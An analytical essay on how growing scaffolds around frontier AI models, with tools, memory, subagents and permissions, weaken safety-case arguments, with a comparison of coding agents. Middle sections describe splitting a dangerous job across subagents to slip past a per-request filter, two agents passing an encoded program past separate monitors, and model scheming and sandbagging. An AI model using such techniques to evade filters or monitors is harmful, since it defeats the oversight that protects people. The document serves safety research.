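# Why scaffolding around frontier AI models keeps growing, and what the growth does to safety cases

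## Models, scaffolds and safety cases

A large language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People seldom use one without a scaffold, which is software that assembles the model's input and turns its output into actions, such as running a program, opening a file or sending an email. Scaffolds have grown a great deal since 2022, and a developer can change one without changing the model. But arguments that a model is safe often rest on tests of that model in one or a few scaffolds. Whether such an argument still holds when the scaffold changes depends on how scaffolds work and on what the argument assumes about them.

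Much of the literature calls the same software a harness. Some authors distinguish the two, using "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then runs it. But *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold as it runs, so the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

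### One bug, with and without a scaffold

Suppose a fault in a web application's login code makes three automated tests fail. A programmer using only the model pastes the code and the error message into a prompt and asks for a repair. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for fragments of text. The model generates more tokens, and software converts those back into words. This is a single model call. The repair it suggests may well be right, but the model had only the pasted text to work from, and nobody has run the tests yet. The programmer copies the new code into the file, runs the tests and, if one still fails, pastes the new error message back in. A scaffold automates this copying, running and pasting.

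Anthropic describes nearly the same case in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent (an agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act over many steps). The programmer types a one-line request for a fix. The scaffold sends the model that line, along with standing instructions and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model outputs a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the output (three failures) to the text and calls the model again. On the second turn the model outputs calls to read two files, the login code and its tests, and the scaffold supplies their contents. On the third turn the model outputs calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth it outputs ordinary text with no tool call, which signals the scaffold to stop.

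OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that while the loop runs, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, with the latest material at the end. Codex sends the history again with every request. The model's only information about the earlier part of the job is what the scaffold put in the text.

Now suppose the fault is somewhere in a large body of code and takes hours to find. The model requests a search for every file that mentions the login function, and the scaffold adds the matches to the model's input. The model also writes itself a note, for example that the tests fail unless a certain database is running. The next day's session starts without the previous conversation, but the scaffold loads the note. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session by loading the first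 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes file, whichever comes first.

Hours of test output also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. For Codex, this window has to hold both the prompt and the reply. One remedy is for the model to delegate a question, such as when the fault first appeared, to a subagent, which is another model call with its own context window. The subagent may read forty files, but the main model receives only its final answer. The other remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the long working history with a shorter summary. Anthropic also describes a milder measure, which drops old tool results that the scaffold could fetch again but keeps a record of the calls.

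The summary produced by compaction may omit an instruction given at the start of the job, such as one to leave the payment code alone. Anthropic warns users of this and advises them to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the scaffold adds to every request.

### The layers of a scaffold

Six layers of scaffolding account for most of what happened to the bug. Each layer lets the model do something it otherwise couldn't, and also changes the text the model works from.

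| Layer | What it lets the model do | What it changes in the text the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Run commands, edit files, search the web | Adds a description of each tool, then the result of each use |
| Retrieval | Work from material that nobody pasted in | Inserts files, pages or search results during the task |
| Memory | Use findings from earlier sessions | Inserts saved notes, often at the start |
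| Planning | Follow a sequence of steps through a long job | Adds a task list, which the model can revise |
| Orchestration | Split a job among several model calls | Gives each subagent its own text and passes back its result |
| Permissions | Take some actions freely, others only with approval or not at all | Adds rules, and a rejection message when the scaffold blocks a call |

Researchers list different scaffold components. Gertler and colleagues count eight and treat the technical boundary around the agent's programs as separate from permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a shorter list, based on what happens when each part is removed. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it can't change anything outside its own text. Without some context management, old output piles up and crowds out what matters. Without controls, nobody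 can tell whether the agent did what it reports having done. By this test, memory and subagents are optional, consistent with the four-turn repair above, which needed neither.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces scaffolding to one job, giving the model at every step the text it needs and nothing misleading. That description fits retrieval, memory and planning well. In Codex, for example, the model plans by calling a tool that updates a list of steps. The description fits permissions less well, because a permission rule can exist as text, as code, or as both. Codex inserts a message describing which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user. Such an instruction may influence the model, but it does not stop a command from running. Separate software enforces the boundary, and only for commands that go through Codex's own command-line tool.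 Bolin notes that tools a user connects from outside have to supply their own guardrails.

A sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and networks an agent's programs can reach, does not make permissions redundant. Gertler and colleagues observe that the two fail independently, since a program can stay inside its sandbox and still delete work there without authorisation.

*Harness^2* (2026) lists eight editable components of a scaffold, and subagents are the only one that adds a new context. This difference between orchestration and the other layers matters for testing. While a longer memory file changes the input to one model, a subagent works from separate input and gives the main model its conclusions without the material behind them.

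A configuration is one model in one particular version of a scaffold, with its tools, prompts and permissions. Gertler and colleagues argue that a test score is a property of the configuration, though people usually attribute it to the model alone. Some agents can now edit their own tools and settings, so the configuration may have changed by the end of a job.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread as an alternative to checking designs against fixed rules, which looked like a poor way to make companies think about their own hazards after a run of industrial accidents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI*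 that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent harm, though most practitioners consider them effective.

The parts have plain meanings, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, set out. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds. An invented case for a coding assistant might run:

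1. Scope: the model, sold inside a coding assistant, for the coming year.
2. Claim: the model cannot break into a company's network unaided.
3. Argument: a break-in requires finding a weakness, and a model that finds none in practice networks will find none in real ones.
4. Evidence: in 200 attempts on practice networks, using a command line, the model found no weakness.

The argument is most likely to go wrong in line 3, which links the 200 failures to the claim. If the developer gives the assistant subagents in March, the failures will still have happened, but they may no longer support the claim. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their own sketch of a safety case, which includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting. Once gains exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

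Stating the scope of a safety case is also an old practice. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a Ministry of Defence standard under which a case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Engineers can usually specify the application and environment of a reactor or an aircraft and expect them to stay the same. Lee and colleagues doubt that this is true of AI, because an AI system's risks change with its scaffolding and the setting in which it is used, and the company running an application may not control when the underlying model changes.

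Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model or product, a document that reports its capabilities and the results of safety tests. A system card can supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues argue that a collection of relevant information becomes a safety case only when somebody explains why it is sufficient.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber stands for the AI system, and the theft for whatever catastrophe the developer must rule out.

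In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model could not carry out dangerous tasks under any realistic circumstances, and supports this by showing that it fails at tasks chosen to stand in for them. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to carry out dangerous tasks if unrestricted, but claims that restrictions such as monitoring or a sandbox prevent it. The developer then has to show that neither the model nor its users can get round those restrictions.

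In a trustworthiness argument, the robber has the ability and opportunity to take the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. This is harder to support because good behaviour in tests may not continue in use, where there are more inputs and the stakes are real. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security firm and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager represents an AI adviser whose judgement about other AI systems is at least as reliable as that of human experts.

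Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models improved, starting with inability. That was reasonable in 2024, when AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks and that capability tests were therefore enough. Inability arguments look less secure now. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that these arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

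Barrett and colleagues also show how easily the types of safety case can be confused. Google DeepMind had published what it described as an inability case about scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. They argue that this was a control case, because it assumed a certain level of oversight. A customer who buys the model does not get that oversight.

### The whole deployment and its parts

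A developer also has to decide what the safety case is about. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the macrosystem, which is everything deployed together, from its subsystems. Their example of a macrosystem is the millions of copies of GPT-4 that OpenAI runs, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting use. A subsystem is a small group within it, such as one copy and the models that monitor it. To describe the macrosystem, the developer may have to specify how its models are scaffolded.

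The division exists because nobody can test millions of copies at once. The developer first asks whether a subsystem could cause a catastrophe on its own. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and with ten thousand subsystems and a probability of one in ten thousand each, that comes to about 63 per cent. Clymer and colleagues reject this as a model of the real risk, because developers react to failures. Suppose they withdraw every copy as soon as they catch one serious attempt. What counts then is whether an attempt succeeds before they catch one, and if attempts are independent the probability of that is

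P(success) ÷ [P(success) + P(caught)].

If 2 per cent of attempts succeed and 18 per cent get caught, a system that keeps trying has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before it is caught. Even this estimate is optimistic, since a system that fails without being noticed may learn something useful for the next try. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing the system some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

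The developer then assesses what subsystems could do together. Many copies that pool their findings might complete weapons research that no single copy could, so the developer would measure how the quality of the work changes with ten, a hundred and a thousand copies. Scaffolds complicate the division between assessing subsystems individually and assessing them together. When the bug-fixing agent begins to delegate, several models exchange text where one had worked alone, and an analyst who had treated the agent as one unit has to consider the interactions inside it.

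In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment window and want a reassessment before anyone extends the window. Feakins and colleagues object that in established industries a case begins with development and runs until decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe because of choices their engineers made throughout, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. The objection is fair for development, which *Safety Cases* largely leaves aside. It is weaker for the period after release, because Clymer and colleagues also ask auditors to keep checking whether a case still holds and to revoke approval if it does not.

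Barrett and colleagues sketched such a case from the customer's side, for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The company's claims cover one combination of model, scaffold and permissions, not the model in general. After any update to that combination, the agent may not add code until the company has validated it again. Even so, one of their unresolved doubts, marked as high in severity, is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

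The doubt also applies to much smaller changes. The developer of the bug-fixing agent might lengthen its memory file or let it call a subagent without changing the model. If every safety test used the old configuration, it is unclear what the results show about the new one.

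## How a safety argument depends on the scaffold

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out that these frameworks already rely on inability arguments, though mostly without stating them. Writing out such an argument makes its assumptions about scaffolds explicit.

### The inability argument in steps

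Let *c*(*m*, *s*) be the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* on a set of test tasks, and let *T* be the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Testers try the model in several scaffolds. The gap between their best result and *T* is the safety margin, *d*. The argument runs:

1. A model that scores below *T* on the test tasks cannot cause the harm in question.
2. In the tested scaffolds, the best score was *T* − *d*.
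3. No scaffold used during the deployment raises that best score by *d* or more.
4. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm during the deployment.

Line 1 depends on choosing good tasks, and tests can establish line 2. Line 3, the scaffold premise, concerns software that other people may write after testing ends. A developer who concludes from a low score alone that the model is safe has assumed this premise without defending it.

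Clymer and colleagues say the developer must show that the system stays incapable of the test tasks even if people modify it during deployment, and that the red team (the people who play the attacker in tests) is about as good as real users at finding ways to do harm. They concede that a red team will probably miss the best scaffold for a given task. The developer can make up for this with a margin so wide that progress in scaffolds is unlikely to use it up, or can watch that progress and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal requires keeping the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secure, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others hold.

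They recommend fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the task, to look for hidden ability. In the notation above, fine-tuning changes *m* but not *s*. A model with no hidden ability left might still do better once it can save notes or call ten copies of itself.

### When small gains add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best tested score is 60 and the threshold is 80, so the margin is 20. After release the developer adds a memory file, then web search, then subagents, and each addition raises the score by 8 points. A reviewer who compares each addition with the 20-point margin approves all three. But the score climbs to 68, 76 and then 84, which is over the threshold. The reviewer should have compared each addition with the remaining margin, which was only 4 points before the last one.

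This sum assumes that the gains are additive, meaning that each addition is worth 8 points whatever else the scaffold contains. In general, for two additions *a* and *b*,

*c*(*m*, *s* + *a* + *b*) = *c*(*m*, *s*) + gain from *a* alone + gain from *b* alone + interaction.

The interaction is negative when the additions overlap. If memory and web search often supply the same fact, search might add 3 points instead of the 8 it would add alone. If subagents then add 4, the model stays below the threshold with a final score of 75. The interaction is positive when the additions depend on each other. A task might require a browser to find a document and memory to keep its contents until the next day. Either one alone would add nothing, but together they might add 25 points.

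Testing each addition to a scaffold separately cannot reveal how the additions interact. Testing every combination is impractical, because a scaffold with ten optional parts has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions.

There is some reason to expect the gains from different parts of a scaffold to overlap. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that task success rises steeply with the first few parts and then levels off. If so, adding a part after testing should raise task success less when the developer tested in a rich scaffold than in a bare one. But the study presents this curve only as a guiding intuition, for one model on a fixed set of tasks. It also cites an experiment in which the effect varied by part. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and tools added 3.3, while changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions) took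 away 2.3.

The same addition can also help much more on one task than on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expressed such gains as the multiple of training compute needed to produce the same improvement. One of its examples was Minerva, a mathematics model that Google fine-tuned from a general one. Researchers then added majority voting, in which software collects many answers from the model and submits the most common one. Voting multiplied the estimated gain by about 700 on hard competition problems and by 1.2 on school word problems. The paper calls some of its estimates implausibly high, so the figure of 700 is unreliable. Even so, the contrast suggests that a safety margin measured on one kind of task may not hold on another.

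For tasks that a bare model could not do, the paper often gave no figure, because there was no starting score to improve on. Safety cases have the same problem, because a model that scores zero on a full cyberattack could be one missing tool away from success or nowhere near it. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest also scoring the model on component tasks and on easier versions of the full task.

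### What the templates do about later scaffolds

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The template starts from a particular attacker, method and target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The argument fails if the model would let the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

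The scaffold premise is part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. At the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools and scaffolds, fine-tune it, and keep revising the set-up until more work brings little improvement. They also watch public leaderboards for AI agents, code-sharing sites and new papers to learn what enhancements other people are using. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, so they use conservative thresholds, set low enough that an unexpected gain would not necessarily make the model dangerous. In the notation above, this enlarges *d*.

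How much effort testers must put into elicitation depends on the attacker they assume, and the template allows limited elicitation if that attacker is unsophisticated. This was reasonable when building a good scaffold took skill. Now a non-expert can install a commercial coding agent, so the weakest attacker in the template may have one of the stronger scaffolds.

The template also includes protocols for taking the system offline and for revising the safety case when circumstances change. Both appear as evidence for a claim about novel kinds of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part because the evidence is attached directly to the claim, with no argument for why it is enough. A plan to revise the case shows that the developer intends to react, but not that the reaction would come in time. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could happen too fast for the monitoring to catch,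 and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

AISI presented the same template to a wider audience in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* (2024) and wrote that the approach should work well for other risks. It added that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold *T*. Near *T*, it matters much more whether the tests capture the real danger, whether *T* is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Errors of this kind reduce the same margin that a better scaffold would reduce.

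A second invented example shows how quickly confidence in a rule-out, a finding that the model falls below the threshold, can fall. Suppose that better scaffolds and testing errors together are worth 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 and a bell-shaped distribution. If the model scores 60 against a threshold of 80, the chance that they close the 20-point gap is about 2 per cent. At a score of 65 the chance is 16 per cent, and at 70 it is 50 per cent, even though 70 still counts as a rule-out.

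Buhl and colleagues would support the size of their one-year buffer with a forecast based on past trends. The developer would also have to list in advance which changes to the system the safety case covers and which require a new case. This is the most explicit treatment of the scaffold premise in these templates, but it relies on someone estimating what other people will invent over a year. Buhl and colleagues called how to handle such enhancements an open question.

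Developers' own documents can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25 per cent for how it accounts for later enhancements in capability assessments. The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements the developer had used and what forecasts justified the size of its buffer. AISI wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025) that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Its open questions included whether testers elicit capabilities correctly and how far their results generalise.

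### When a filter reads part of a task

A control argument, which relies on safeguards, depends on the scaffold in two ways. Clymer and colleagues give it the same steps as an inability argument, except that the model is tested on getting round the safeguards. A better scaffold can raise the model's score on those tests, as on any others. It can also change what information reaches the safeguards.

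Suppose a filter reads each request to a model and blocks the dangerous ones. A scaffold splits a dangerous job into five requests, each harmless on its own, sends them to five subagents and combines the answers. The filter works exactly as it did in testing, but the job gets through. A developer who relies on the filter assumes that whatever makes a job dangerous will appear in a single request.

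More filters of the same kind would not help much. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent, but a divided task gets past both for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues ask developers who rely on several layers of protection to look for such shared causes of failure and show that each is unlikely.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that safe agents can form an unsafe pair. In its model, an agent is unsafe if it ever runs a program from a dangerous set. One agent only sends a number to its partner. The partner runs a dangerous program if it receives a particular number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, whatever its input, but the pair is unsafe exactly when the first agent sends the number that triggers the second. A list of approved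 agents therefore can't determine which pairs are safe.

Franco and Gershenson show how two agents can run a dangerous program in pieces. One agent encodes the input with a simple code, and the other decodes it and does the rest. Each agent's monitor checks only that agent's program against a list of dangerous programs. Neither program is on the list, so even a monitor that recognised every listed program would let both through. The proof relies on a strict definition, under which a program matches a listed one only if it behaves identically on every input. A sensible reviewer would probably stop a program that decodes its input and then does something dangerous, but only if they were reviewing that agent's program. Franco and Gershenson note that the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own monitor.

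The title of their paper refers to a broader result, that no algorithm can decide for every possible agent whether it will run a dangerous program. With limits on memory the question becomes decidable, but no known method is fast in every case. These are worst-case results, while a safety case has to cover one particular system, which its developer can build to be easier to check.

Parts can also combine badly without an attacker. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes groups of models whose output changed with the order in which they contributed, and in which an early judgement spread whether or not it was right. Separate defences can also interfere with each other, so *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of testing methods for agents, does not assume that defences against malicious instructions in the input will still work alongside procedures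 for failing safely. Developers therefore need to test the combination as well as each part.

### From good conduct in chat to long tasks

A developer might argue instead that the model is trustworthy because it behaved well in thousands of test conversations, and so will behave well when it works alone for hours. This argument holds only if long tasks do not differ from conversations in ways that affect the model's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues call a systematic difference between testing and use a distribution shift, and two of their examples apply closely to scaffolds. A system's preferences might drift over a run much longer than any test, or a system that behaved well with few options might find an unintended way to satisfy its preferences once it has more. Memory and compaction allow longer runs, and tools give the model more options.

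A model's conduct can also change while its preferences stay the same, because a rule is missing from the text it receives. Many scaffolds retrieve stored notes by their similarity to the current query. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of a query about investment advice, which may not retrieve the agent's safety constraints. The constraints are still stored, but they are not in the model's context when it chooses an action. In pilot experiments, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) identified two similar mechanisms. One scaffold dropped part of the question when it divided the work, and another replaced the system prompt.

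Longer tasks weaken the safety argument even if nothing else changes. Suppose testers find no lapses in 1,000 chat replies. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the lapse rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per reply, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one lapse is about 1.5 per cent in a five-reply conversation and above 99 per cent in a task of 2,000 independent steps. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 replies without a lapse are not enough to show it.

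### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying the context in which people will use a model. For example, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model never receives. Guaranteeing that a model never writes such an email would require it to refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly lie outside the model, such as in email scanners.

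Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. But the reasoning also applies to scaffolds. A subagent that receives one-fifth of a job is in the same position as the model that writes the email, because neither has the information that would reveal the harm. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, accordingly tests the model, scaffold and environment together.

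Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. His position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the two titles suggest. He is writing about where to intervene, and they agree that training models to refuse some requests is useful. Their main claim is about where a safety question can be answered, which is what matters for a safety case.

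An inability argument can rest on the model alone if *c*(*m*, *s*) stays below *T* for every scaffold anyone could build. That is plausible for a very weak model such as OpenAI's early GPT-2, which Clymer and colleagues consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. As models improve and the margin below *T* shrinks, the argument depends increasingly on the scaffold.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits, whereas research on frontier AI typically considers the model apart from any specific application. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the same engineering tradition, object to proposals to divide the work into separate safety cases, such as one for the first stage of training. They argue that this overlooks how development decisions affect one another. They also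 warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a system.

Feakins and colleagues recommend that engineers keep a log of hazards, reduce the risk from each, and make a named person or body responsible for accepting whatever risk remains. For a coding agent, the log could list the addition of subagents as a hazard before anyone added them. That would make the scaffold premise much harder to overlook. Engineers still could not use the log to work out how many points subagents add, and Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of older industries to work poorly for frontier AI.

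### Stronger tests and protective scaffolds

A developer can solve much of this problem by testing the model in a stronger scaffold than any user has. In the first worked example, suppose the score of 60 came from the testers' best scaffold, and the product on sale scores only 50. The same three additions would bring the product to 74, still short of 80, so the scaffold premise holds.

The testers' lead over users shrinks with time, however, because testers may stop at release while users can keep improving their scaffolds throughout deployment. The developer also has little incentive to build the strongest scaffold for testing. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company that builds a powerful hacking system around its own model may discover that the model can hack and have no way to prevent it. They would prefer outside organisations to lead such tests.

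A safety argument also has to account for the ways a scaffold can make a system safer. A scaffold can require a person's approval before a risky action, and it is a good place for a monitor that reads every subagent's work, which would help when a task is divided among them. In simulated workplaces, *ClawsBench* (2026) found that giving agents skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) raised the rate of unsafe actions, and that an additional prompt counteracted the increase.

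Protection that comes from a scaffold, such as an approval step, belongs in a control argument and covers only the people who use that scaffold. A customer with API access to the same model can write a scaffold without an approval step. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also leave out the developer's filters.

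## What source code and release histories show

Source code and release dates show what developers have added to scaffolds since 2022, what they later removed, and how fast they worked. They cannot confirm the scaffold premise, because it concerns future software.

### From ReAct to SWE-agent, 2022 to 2024

Early attempts to get more out of a model concentrated on the prompt. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that better wording can clarify a task but cannot supply facts the model lacks or keep track of a situation that changes during the work. In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It writes a thought about what to do next, then an action such as a search, and receives the result before its next thought. The four-turn bug repair follows this pattern.

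Later developers kept ReAct and built on it. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, found that seven use a ReAct loop as their main control structure. Eleven combine several kinds of loop. For example, an agent might write a plan, run a ReAct loop for each step, and start again if the tests still fail.

In 2023 many developers built such loops with LangChain, a library of ready-made parts for calling models and connecting tools, instead of writing them by hand. AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular the same year, ran the loop with little supervision; the user typed a goal, and the model generated its own next steps.

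Coding agents still run in a loop, but they no longer use frameworks to run it. *Harness Engineering* searched about four million lines of code from eleven agents for LangChain and more than a dozen similar frameworks, and found none running an agent's loop. It also found that none of the eleven retrieves code by vector retrieval, in which software converts text into lists of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Instead, they rely on keyword search and file names, which do not go stale when somebody edits a file. LangChain has also released its own scaffold, Deep Agents, which has much the same parts as the others.

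SWE-agent (2024) gave models new commands for viewing and editing files, because the terminals and editors they had been using were designed for people. Its developers called these commands an agent-computer interface. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that changing the interface alone can substantially improve the same model's results.

Most coding agents still have purpose-built editing tools, though their developers disagree about the design. Claude Code replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. OpenCode, an open-source agent, tries nine increasingly loose ways of finding the text. Google's Gemini CLI calls a model to repair an edit that fails to match. SWE-agent's successor, from the same team, has no special commands.

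### Connections and permissions, 2024 to 2025

Each new tool still needed its own connecting code in each scaffold. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. A separate program, called a server, offers tools or documents. The scaffold gets a list of them from the server, adds their descriptions to the model's input and forwards the model's calls to the server. Eight of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* support MCP. Pi, an agent with a deliberately small core, leaves MCP out, and its documentation recommends ordinary command-line programs with written instructions instead.

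Each connected tool's description takes up space in the context window. Claude Code therefore shows the model a core set of tools and a search tool for finding the rest, which cuts the opening prompt by about 40 per cent. By July 2026 Codex and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, had similar systems. The size of the context window is a limit of the model, but the scaffold's earlier growth had left less of the window free.

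Anthropic first released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). It ran the familiar loop directly on a programmer's files and terminal. It also loaded a file of project instructions, which *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) found could hold anything from style rules to test commands.

*BountyBench* (May 2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, tested Claude Code and Codex. Its start-up command for Claude Code allowed 11 tools, including one that starts subagents. Claude Code's source code from March 2026 contains 43 tools. The command may not have listed every tool available in 2025, so the true increase could be smaller.

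An agent running on a user's own computer also raises the question of who approves its actions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Dive into Claude Code* that Claude Code's rules for denying an action override its rules for asking the user, which override its rules for allowing the action. Claude Code refers actions it does not recognise to the user. After finding that users approved 93 per cent of requests, Anthropic added a classifier, a model that judges whether an action can go ahead without asking the user. The classifier addresses the limits of users' attention, and a more capable model would not remove the need for it. By July 2026, Codex also had a model reviewing actions that would otherwise need approval.

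### Skills, subagents and memory, 2025 to 2026

A model that can program may still lack information about how a particular company releases its software. Developers package such information as a skill, a folder with an instruction file and sometimes scripts. The scaffold usually shows the model only each skill's name and description, and loads the instructions when a task requires them. By July 2026, nine of the eleven agents supported skills and eight supported MCP.

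Some agents now write skills themselves. Hermes creates and revises them from completed tasks, while Gemini CLI puts proposed skills in an inbox for the user to review. But scaffolds can include features that get little use. Rombaut cites a survey of 2,926 code repositories in which developers rarely configured skills or subagents.

Subagents began largely as a way to save context. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes an automated system for finding and repairing security flaws. The system's developers copied Claude Code's subagent design after studying the tool while preparing for a competition. They noticed that the subagents handled work requiring many tool calls, which left less irrelevant material in the main agent's context.

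By 2026, agents were also using subagents to do more work at once. OpenHands, an open-source agent, switched from delegating tasks one at a time to running them in parallel. Codex can start a subagent for every row of a spreadsheet, and it delegates automatically at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Code can use up to a thousand copies of itself in a single run, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Clymer and colleagues were planning for large deployments when they suggested measuring how a system's work changes with ten, a hundred and a thousand copies, but a single user can now start a run of that size.

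Persistent memory answers the model's lack of any record of earlier sessions. Designs differ mainly in who writes the notes and who checks them:

- In Codex, a background process extracts notes from recent sessions, and a subagent without network access merges them into stored files. Nobody has to approve the result.
- Google removed Gemini CLI's tool for saving memories. The model now edits a notes file with its ordinary editing tools.
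- Hermes allows two files, of 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and gives the model a copy that stays fixed for the session.

A developer who tests a fresh installation of any of these has not tested it with the notes it will hold after six months of use.

### OpenClaw and hosted agents

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, extended the scaffold beyond coding. It connects a model to more than 20 messaging services, including WhatsApp and Slack, and has over a hundred tools. It has no code editor of its own and hands programming to other agents through plugins. According to Liu and colleagues, its permissions layer mainly controls access at the boundary of the system, whereas Claude Code's evaluates individual actions.

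Hosted services run the scaffold on the provider's servers, so a job can continue when the user's computer is off. Claude Code can schedule its own future work and run unattended in the cloud. Amazon sells a hosted scaffold called AgentCore Harness, and InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* compares a finance assistant built on it with a LangChain version that the developer operates. The comparison covers tools, memory, model access, cost control and monitoring, any of which a customer can now leave to the provider.

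Hosting also makes a configuration harder to identify. *Harness Engineering* found that OpenAI delivers Codex's instructions for each model from a server, along with some settings for tools and subagents, and can change them without releasing a new version of the program. Two people running the same installed version on different days may therefore have different configurations, and a safety case that records only the version number would miss the difference.

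### Eleven coding agents compared

The study chose its eleven agents for their spread of design philosophy, maturity and market position. Four are the main coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and seven are open-source projects. The study compared each agent's loop, connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, orchestration and ways of adding extensions. The researchers had examined eight of the agents in April 2026 and kept those copies, so they could see what had changed by July.

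Seven of the agents show the range:

| Agent | Approximate lines of code | Built-in tools | Subagents | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 5,000 (core: 100) | 1 | No | Optional |
| Mistral Vibe | 63,000 | 12 or more | Yes | None |
| Pi | 80,000 to 110,000 | 7 | By extension | By extension |
| Claude Code (March) | 500,000 | 43 | Yes | Optional |
| OpenCode | 578,000 | 17 | Yes | None |
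| Hermes | 642,000 | 69 | Yes | Through outside services |
| Codex | 1.1 million | 25 to 30 | Yes | Built in |

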